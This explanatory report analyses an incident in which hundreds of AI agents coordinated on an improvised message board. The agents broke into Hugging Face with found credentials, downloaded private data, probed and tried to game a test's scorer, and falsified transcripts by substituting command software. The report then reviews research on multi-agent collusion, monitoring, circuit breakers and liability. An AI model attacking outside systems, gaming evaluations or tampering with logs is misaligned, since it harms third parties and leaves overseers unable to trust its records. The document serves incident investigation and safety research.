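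In reasoning that Wijk and colleagues paraphrase, the founder concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and were a collective. This decentralised explanation understated the founder's own influence, since the founder had largely started the behaviour.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget found the board. It took a similar name, and the founder handed over its notes. This successor decided to delegate work and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents over the next few days. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and 5 per cent by 11 July, with an average of 10 per cent while it was active.

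If 500 agents had each assigned the same amount of work, each would have sent 0.2 per cent of the assignments. By that standard the successor was an unusually strong leader, and it was certainly a coordinator. But even on 9 July, other agents sent about four out of five assignments. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that came from the successor, directly or through another agent. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. Agents could also ignore assignments they received.

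Many agents were already pursuing the successor's main aims before it began to organise them. The successor seems to have made the most difference to a project to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Another agent had proposed this project and several had tried it on 9 July, but it had mostly lapsed by the time the successor appointed new agents to run it. They recruited volunteers, one of whom obtained a useful clue on 11 July. Without the successor, the project might have ended on its first day, unless another agent had taken it up.

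The volunteers risked ruining their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part for the benefit of the rest. One agent under this pressure wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, then tried to delay for two hours. It appears to have given in after another agent argued that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The recruiters evidently had influence, but they had to persuade this agent to take part.

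Although they were experienced investigators, Wijk and colleagues did not realise for some time that the successor was an agent, let alone a leader. They saw "PHASEONE" in many messages and took it for a phase of a large project. They learned that it was a name, which the founder had taken from its assigned task, only on their third visit to OpenAI, when they had a much fuller set of records.

### How the attack spread

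The successor did little to start the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July the founder noticed that Hugging Face held a restricted dataset that might be useful, and asked whether any agent had access. The next morning another agent, probably working on an assignment from a third, found working credentials and posted them. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to obtain internal data. Another agent repeated this and reported it on the board, and agents began to abandon their other projects. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90.

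The agent that made the discovery led the others because it knew something they did not, like an animal that has found food. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several, and these were some of the commonest:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
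| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of these agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, which suggests that most were acting on the news rather than on orders. But the researchers did not have time to check the labels closely, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

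The table is also evidence of the agents' motives. In July OpenAI had described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. Wijk and colleagues instead conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Their language model classified this as the main motive of about 60 of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive of about 30. Since most agents showed both motives, OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete rather than wrong.

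New coordinators appeared as the attack grew. An agent called MARB051 posted an alert early on 11 July and opened an area of the board for organising the work, so it may have helped to start the rush to join. Another, JAN183411, made the main technical advance that afternoon and then began assigning agents to different parts of the attack. Hundreds had joined before then, so JAN183411 could not have caused the original rush. It seems to have gained its authority through its success in the attack.

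Agents also influenced one another by example. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, but justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it. Another judged the same activity malicious and refused to take part, though such refusals were uncommon.

### Holds, vetoes and mailboxes

The agents developed rules for shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and they called the agent responsible for a piece of work its "owner". In one team, a file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. A second agent had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It recalled that a teammate had once waited before stepping in. It then announced a countdown, received no veto and replaced the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the second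 agent for taking over.

The rules did not always work this well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky proposal, then went ahead when none arrived. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD. In a third case, an agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a computer the agents had broken into. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first obeyed. The veto stopped only that method, and the attack continued.

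About 5 per cent of the non-file messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify were explicitly about coordination, while just over half shared information or ideas. The 5 per cent figure probably understates how much organising went on, because the researchers classified messages by their opening words, and an assignment could appear inside what looked like an ordinary reply.

Mailboxes show how a practice could have more than one origin. By the evening of 9 July the main list of messages had become unwieldy, so one agent created a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same problem and created its own. Wijk and colleagues believe that this second agent did not know about the first mailbox, and in its reasoning it described the idea as a new convention. Other agents then began to write to the second agent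 at its mailbox, and at least one later agent clearly copied the practice after seeing a different mailbox.

The overcrowded list gave agents the same reason to invent mailboxes, and shared weights may have made them likely to think of the same solution. The practice then spread through copying, and no agent imposed it on the group.

On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents began adding digital signatures to prove who had written a message. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signature apparently without checking it. A later group rediscovered the board and began signing messages too, so the practice outlasted many of the agents that had introduced it.

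### The runs that ended on 12 July

At about 01:30 Universal Time on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. All eleven of the attack's most important known coordinators had stopped by early that morning, and activity directed at Hugging Face fell sharply. This looks like evidence from a removal test that the attack depended on its coordinators.

But in this test, many agents besides the coordinators also stopped. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs ended together, though they think an outside process probably killed them. The attack had also produced little useful information about the scorer, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue. With fewer agents and poor results, activity would have fallen even if no agent had been in charge.

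Suppose 600 agents each send ten messages an hour and 400 of them stop. If the other 200 carry on as before, the total falls from 6,000 to 2,000 messages an hour, and losing the coordinators had no effect on the rest. If the total falls to 500, the remaining agents send only 2.5 messages an hour on average, so the drop in their number doesn't fully explain the fall. They could have slowed down because they lost their coordinators or because they were discouraged. To tell which, an investigator could compare agents that had been working for a lost coordinator with agents that had not. If the first group slowed down much more than the second, the loss of the coordinators probably mattered. The surviving records might be complete enough for this comparison.

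The attack continued after the runs of its eleven known coordinators ended. According to OpenAI, agents were still downloading private data that evening and working inside Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. Another agent became an important coordinator that day, mostly for work directed at OpenAI's own systems. This is evidence that the eleven were not indispensable, although it does not show that the attack would have grown so large without them. The list of eleven may also be biased, because a language model picked them from records of the attack. Most of the attack happened before their runs ended, so an agent that took charge afterwards was less likely to be included.

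The successor is a cleaner comparison. It stopped pursuing the attack after the agents it sent to investigate a possible connection found nothing, and its run ended soon afterwards. The board was busiest on 11 July, when the successor's share of assignments had fallen to about 5 per cent. The attack evidently did not depend on the successor, even though it had done the most to organise the board on 9 July.

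### What the records leave uncertain

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked mostly on events from 7 to 13 July. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that the removals they did not flag were unimportant to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators when making some of their decisions.

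The roughly 285 agent transcripts available to the researchers on the second visit contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board, though a few agents had also communicated elsewhere. Agents had falsified some entries in the final set, but those the researchers found were small, obvious tests.

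The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers, to analyse them. They worried that it adopted the point of view of the agents it read about and might exaggerate how well they coordinated. They had it search all the transcripts for team structures but did not have time to study much of the result. Several kinds of evidence support the broad finding that influence was unequal and shifted between agents. The successor's exact share of assignments is much less certain, because the estimate compares counts from two methods of classifying messages.

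### A mind, a society or a product of training

The intrusion can look like the work of one mind spread over many computers. OpenAI calls the agents a "collective", and the agents used the same word. Most were copies of one model, which may explain why they often understood very terse messages immediately. Whether the intruder is one agent or 700 may not matter to a defender who must stop it quickly.

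However, this description fits the records poorly. Each agent knew only what it had found or read. Agents learned of one another's discoveries through messages, sometimes hours later, and the founders of the two boards did not know about each other. Agents also overwrote one another's work and confused one another's names. Those that gave up their own tasks did so after weighing their own chances against the benefit to the group, and some needed persuading.

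A society with leaders better describes what happened on the board. The agents divided their work, followed some rules and broke others, and listened more to some members than others. But the agents used the words "owner", "team" and "veto" themselves, and a model trained on text about human organisations might use them even if the arrangements had no effect. The veto on the email and the careful replacement of the missing file are better evidence, because in each case an agent changed what it did.

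The agents were also better at dividing up work than at questioning its purpose. By early on 9 July they had a way to obtain the answers to their tasks. They did not use these answers, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The successor spent days directing other agents to work around this check, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version did not include one.

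OpenAI puts more weight on training and the impossible tasks. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents through a collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised other channels when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant over one training run, but its more serious forms became much more common. OpenAI's trainers helped to produce the behaviour without planning it, as Resnick's team did with its line-following robot.

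Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test (198 of 898) but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. These figures do not show whether agents used the board because their tasks were difficult or because they spent longer on them. An agent that cannot solve its task keeps working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

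The evidence about training is suggestive, but OpenAI did not train an otherwise identical model without the collaboration tool and give it the same test. The publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the tendency to join was not confined to the research model. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. That is hard to reconcile with the boards the agents have improvised since May, or with Wijk and colleagues' remark that other companies' agents have made similar ones.

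Training and impossible tasks can explain why so many agents were ready to cheat and to cooperate, but not why hundreds turned to Hugging Face on the same day. That depended on the founder's request, another agent's discovery and the messages that spread it. The second and third explanations therefore explain different parts of what happened, and together they account for the evidence better than the idea of a single mind. The records show no controller of the whole attack, although some agents may have controlled particular projects for a time.

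OpenAI has since tested one part of the design-based explanation. In preliminary experiments, its agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level when they had the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product. To find out how much the group contributed, OpenAI would also have to run the same tasks in a sealed environment, with and without a way for the agents to communicate.

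## What the explanation changes in a safety analysis

After an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, the right repair to make before the agents run again depends on how they came to act together. If each lamp in the four rows draws 2 amps for an instant as it flashes, and the fuse blows above 15 amps, one lamp is harmless, but ten flashing together draw 20 amps and blow the fuse.

Switching off lamp 1 protects the fuse only in the clock row. In the other rows, nine lamps still flash together and draw 18 amps. The mains row needs its pump repaired, and the preset row needs its timers set to different moments. In the adjustment row, restarting the lamps at different moments works only until they adjust to one another and flash together again, so the repairer also has to disconnect the signal wire.

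### The cost of each error

An investigator who wrongly believes that a group of agents had a controller will usually find a candidate, because some agent always sends the most messages. Deleting that agent does little if the others can carry on without it. If the agents are all copies of one model, its replacement will have the same weights. The investigator may also test each agent separately for signs of a plot and, if she finds none, clear them all and put the same group back to work.

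When analysts miss a real controller, the operator remains free to continue. If Anthropic had treated the 2025 espionage campaign as misbehaviour by Claude and only retrained the model, the operators could have resumed their work with another company's model.

Some measures work under either explanation. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials without knowing who was using them. The explanation matters more for the decision to restart. Suppose an investigator is 70 per cent sure that a group had no controller. If she only closes the channel between its members, there is a 30 per cent chance that she has left a controller free to try again. If a repeat would be serious, she should keep looking for a controller.

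### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Safety tests that examine agents one at a time can miss three kinds of group failure described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome when another was available that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete.

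One experiment demonstrated miscoordination between two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules. When an ambulance came up behind them on a two-lane road, the American version was supposed to pull over to the right and the Indian version to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. Either model would probably have passed a test among drivers who followed its own rules. The experiment did not include a pair trained on the same rules, so it does not rule out that the training simply made the models worse drivers.

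Conflict can arise even if every agent does what its owner wants. Suppose two people's agents share a computing cluster, and each can submit its job five times to get ahead in the queue. If both do, neither gains a place and the cluster wastes time on duplicates. Both agents would still pass a test of whether each serves its owner. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can worsen the group's results, and notes that agents that meet by chance may have no team leader to settle such disputes.

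Collusion could undermine safety measures as well as markets, because many proposed safeguards use one AI system to check another. Hammond and colleagues found few studies of whether these safeguards would still work if the two systems cooperated. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a manifesto for research on groups of agents, argues that agents that avoid deceptive alliances when tested alone may form them in certain networks.

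*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves mathematically that safe agents can form an unsafe group. It constructs two sets of numbered agents, α and β. No agent ever calls a dangerous program when it runs alone, but an α and a β together do so whenever their numbers match. This could happen if, for example, each α posts its number and each β runs the program only when it reads its own number.

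With 100 agents of each kind, all 200 individual tests would find no problem, although 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs are unsafe. A tester who tried 50 random pairs would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing every unsafe one. These agents exist only for the proof, which shows that individual tests cannot guarantee a group's safety, but not how often real groups fail.

### Did interaction cause the failure?

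In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of language-model groups, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can easily mistake a weakness that an agent has on its own for an effect of interaction. They recommend repeating the same test with the links between agents removed. The comparison could come out as follows, using made-up failure rates.

| Failures without links | Failures with links | What interaction did |
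|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Nothing: the group inherited the failure |
| 5% | 40% | Amplified the failure |
| 0% | 15% | Produced the failure |

This comparison makes no sense for collusion, because an agent cannot collude alone. The experimenter has to keep the agents' relationship and change something else, such as whether sellers that see each other's prices can also exchange private messages.

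Yang and colleagues add that interaction can also reduce risk. If one agent checks another's work, the pair may fail less often than either would alone, and tests of each agent alone would then overstate the danger. The group therefore has to be tested as a whole. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the agents in the arrangement they will work in, over many rounds of interaction, because some failures take time to develop.

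A company that runs all the agents can test them together. On the open internet, nobody knows in advance which agents will meet, and agents may create more agents during a task. Hammond and colleagues suggest that rival developers may have to test their agents together, but expect commercial secrecy to make this difficult.

### Abilities that only the group has

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the same argument to what a group can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that it will arrive as a single model, which its developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it might first arise across a group of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own, which they call patchwork AGI.

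The argument is partly economic. The best model costs too much to use for everything, so companies will buy many cheaper specialist agents, and standard protocols will let these agents find one another and pass work along. For example, one agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures and a third runs the calculations. An orchestrator then combines the results into a financial report that none of them could have produced alone.

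This example has a coordinator, the orchestrator, so it does not show general ability arising without one. Tomašev and colleagues say only that it is "not inconceivable" that this could happen too, if agents can borrow or buy one another's skills. They also say that their proposals are meant for a future network of agents, not the present one.

Another objection is that single models may make the patchwork unnecessary. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put one model at 16 hours or more. Specialists could still be cheaper, but the limits of single models are now a weaker reason to expect a patchwork.

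If a patchwork did form, people might not notice at first, because there would be no new model to announce. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that stay closely connected. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) uses their hypothesis to argue that checking each agent is not enough to assure the whole system.

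Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in groups, because people can inspect and limit the messages between agents, while the reasoning inside a single model is harder to examine. But people can only monitor channels they know about, and OpenAI had not meant the software service that the Hugging Face attackers used to carry messages.

### Where to intervene

If twelve agents can communicate only through a hub, removing the hub isolates all of them. Suppose instead that they form a ring, with each agent linked to its two nearest neighbours on each side. Removing any one agent leaves the other eleven connected, because the agents next to the gap are linked directly.

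Removing any two or three agents does not split the ring either. Removing four splits it only if they are two pairs of neighbours with agents left between the pairs on both sides. This is true of 42 of the 495 ways to choose four agents, so removing four at random would split the ring about one time in 12. An investigator would have to remove eight agents to leave every remaining agent without a link.

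The hub may only pass messages on, as robot 1 did between two groups of robots, without being in charge of anything. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had no overall controller, but most of their messages went through one board, so blocking it would have cut most of their links at once. Clearing the board would have done less, because the agents soon set up new boards after OpenAI erased the June messages.

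When removing individual agents is not enough, the developer has to change something that affects all of them, usually the channel, the incentives or the shared model.

Tomašev and colleagues propose controlling the channel with gateways that check what passes between agents, and automatic circuit breakers that slow or halt the group if messages suddenly increase. The five-second pause in the flash crash was a circuit breaker of this kind. Agents might learn to stay just below the threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep it secret.

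They also suggest a tiny charge for each interaction, though they acknowledge that this could have drawbacks. At one cent each, the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face incident would have cost $700. That seems too little to have stopped agents that were risking their own tasks, even if those agents had cared about money.

Incentives are a better target when the members have a common reason to misbehave. For example, an agent with an impossible task has little to gain by continuing honestly. A developer could remove such tasks, or let agents report them as impossible without losing marks. Neither change would help if the agents would have attacked outside systems anyway.

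If 30 of 100 agents still attack outside systems when they run separately, closing the channel will not solve the problem, because the shared model tends to do this even without influence from other copies. The developer could retrain the model or replace some of the copies with a different one, though that model may have faults of its own.

### Responsibility without a controller

Calling a harm emergent can sound like saying nobody is to blame. A company could argue that it told no agent to attack anyone and could not have predicted what hundreds of them would do together. Some people worry instead that investigators will blame one engineer or one agent and leave the faulty arrangement in place.

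Someone can be responsible for a collective behaviour even when no one is controlling it, as the preset lamps show. Their maker isn't controlling them on the evening the fuse blows. But if the maker sold the lamps in rows of ten and set every timer to the same second, it could have calculated their combined current beforehand. Under negligence law, someone with a duty of care can be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against a harm they should have expected, whether or not they gave an order.

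It is harder to decide what the developer of an AI agent should have expected. Hammond and colleagues note that courts have said little about this so far, and that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have foreseen it, perhaps neither is liable. Each incident makes ignorance a weaker defence, so OpenAI could more plausibly have called the agents' message boards a surprise in May than in July.

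When several companies' agents cause harm together, a court also has to divide the cost. Hammond and colleagues suggest that *joint and several liability* could help. It lets the victim recover the full amount from any liable company, which can then claim shares from the others. Suppose three companies are equally responsible for $900,000 of damage and one is bankrupt. The victim can still recover the whole sum from the other two. If each company owed only its own third, the victim would get $600,000.

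Courts have also held people liable when nobody could tell which of them caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. A similar rule could help someone injured by agents whose owners all blame one another.

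Tomašev and colleagues draw on company law, under which a firm can be liable as a whole for what its employees do together. The comparison works best for a lasting group with one owner. Unlike a firm, a group of 500 agents with different owners that cooperates for an afternoon has no registered name or assets of its own. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore tie each agent's identity to a legal owner, including agents that other agents create, and require a deposit before an agent takes on high-risk work.

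Some laws already limit the use of emergence as an excuse. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot answer a claim for damages by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The European Union's revised product liability rules cover software and do not require proof of negligence. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, so a developer that tested its agent only in isolation could face liability. But only individuals can claim compensation under the rules, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use them.

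In the United States, a proposed Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to the Office of Representative Lieu. A separate bipartisan bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought there might be only a remote chance that Congress would pass any AI safety law before the November 2026 election. Halting a model would stop all its copies whether or not one of them was in charge, but agents running on other models could continue.

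In a letter of 9 September, members of Congress asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and every channel they had used to coordinate (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). They also asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages that its agents had posted on public websites. The members hold OpenAI accountable for how it supervised its agents, without suggesting that anyone at the company directed them.

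Air safety offers one way to find systemic faults without excusing anyone. American accident investigators look for causes, and lawyers may not use the safety board's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages. Courts decide separately who should pay. If the same rule covered AI investigations, investigators could criticise a design without having to prove that anyone was at fault, and a court could still hold the company liable.

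### Records that tell the explanations apart

To tell a controller from a common cause or a chain of local influences, an investigator needs several kinds of record.

| Record | What it can help to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of each agent, its model and its owner | Whether many accounts have one operator | One person may register several identities |
| Messages and files exchanged | Whether agents influenced one another | Agents may also use an unrecorded channel |
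| Times of messages and actions | Who acted first, or whether many acted at once | Clocks on different machines may disagree |
| Instructions, including later prompts | Whether a person directed the agents or only set them up | The person may have used another system |
| Training history | Whether the agents had the tendency before they met | Different kinds of training can produce the same tendency |

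Small timing errors in message records can make a follower look like the leader. Suppose an agent replies to a message after one second, but its clock is two seconds behind the sender's. The records will then show the reply one second before the message that prompted it.

In July 2026 METR proposed a standard for investigating serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead the investigations, or at least review them in depth. The investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether copies of a model colluded. They would also look for training that had reinforced the behaviour. They would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, permission to run the models themselves, and a way to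 search the training data.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues conducted a narrower one. They had transcripts and could question OpenAI's staff, but they could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and their remit did not cover its training. They could therefore estimate how many assignments the founder's successor had sent, but not find out why so many agents were ready to cooperate. In his letter, Senator Blumenthal also asks whether OpenAI restricted the information the investigators received.

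Agents can also falsify the records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their set. Some agents had replaced part of the software that runs their commands, so a transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". In these cases the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not human investigators, but the same method could deceive both.

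In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their recording tools as carefully as other critical security systems. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new weaknesses.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a log that systems can add to but not delete from. Each entry would include a code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry would leave a visible mismatch. This would protect entries from later tampering, including any that were false when written. To detect the substituted commands, an investigator would have to compare this log with a second one from a machine the agents could not reach.

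Keeping more records also creates risks. A full log of agents' messages would contain their users' private correspondence and perhaps their passwords. Yang and colleagues warn that broad monitoring of a system can concentrate sensitive information and control in one place. A company could reduce the danger by storing the log separately and opening it only after an incident, though the log would then be less useful for detecting incidents.

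Even a complete log would not show which part of the training had produced a tendency. To find out, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers train a model without part of its original data and see whether the behaviour changes. This is a removal test that takes away part of the designer's work instead of a member of the group. For the Hugging Face attackers, researchers could use it to make the missing comparison with a model trained without the collaboration tool. That would be expensive, but they could first try it on a smaller model.
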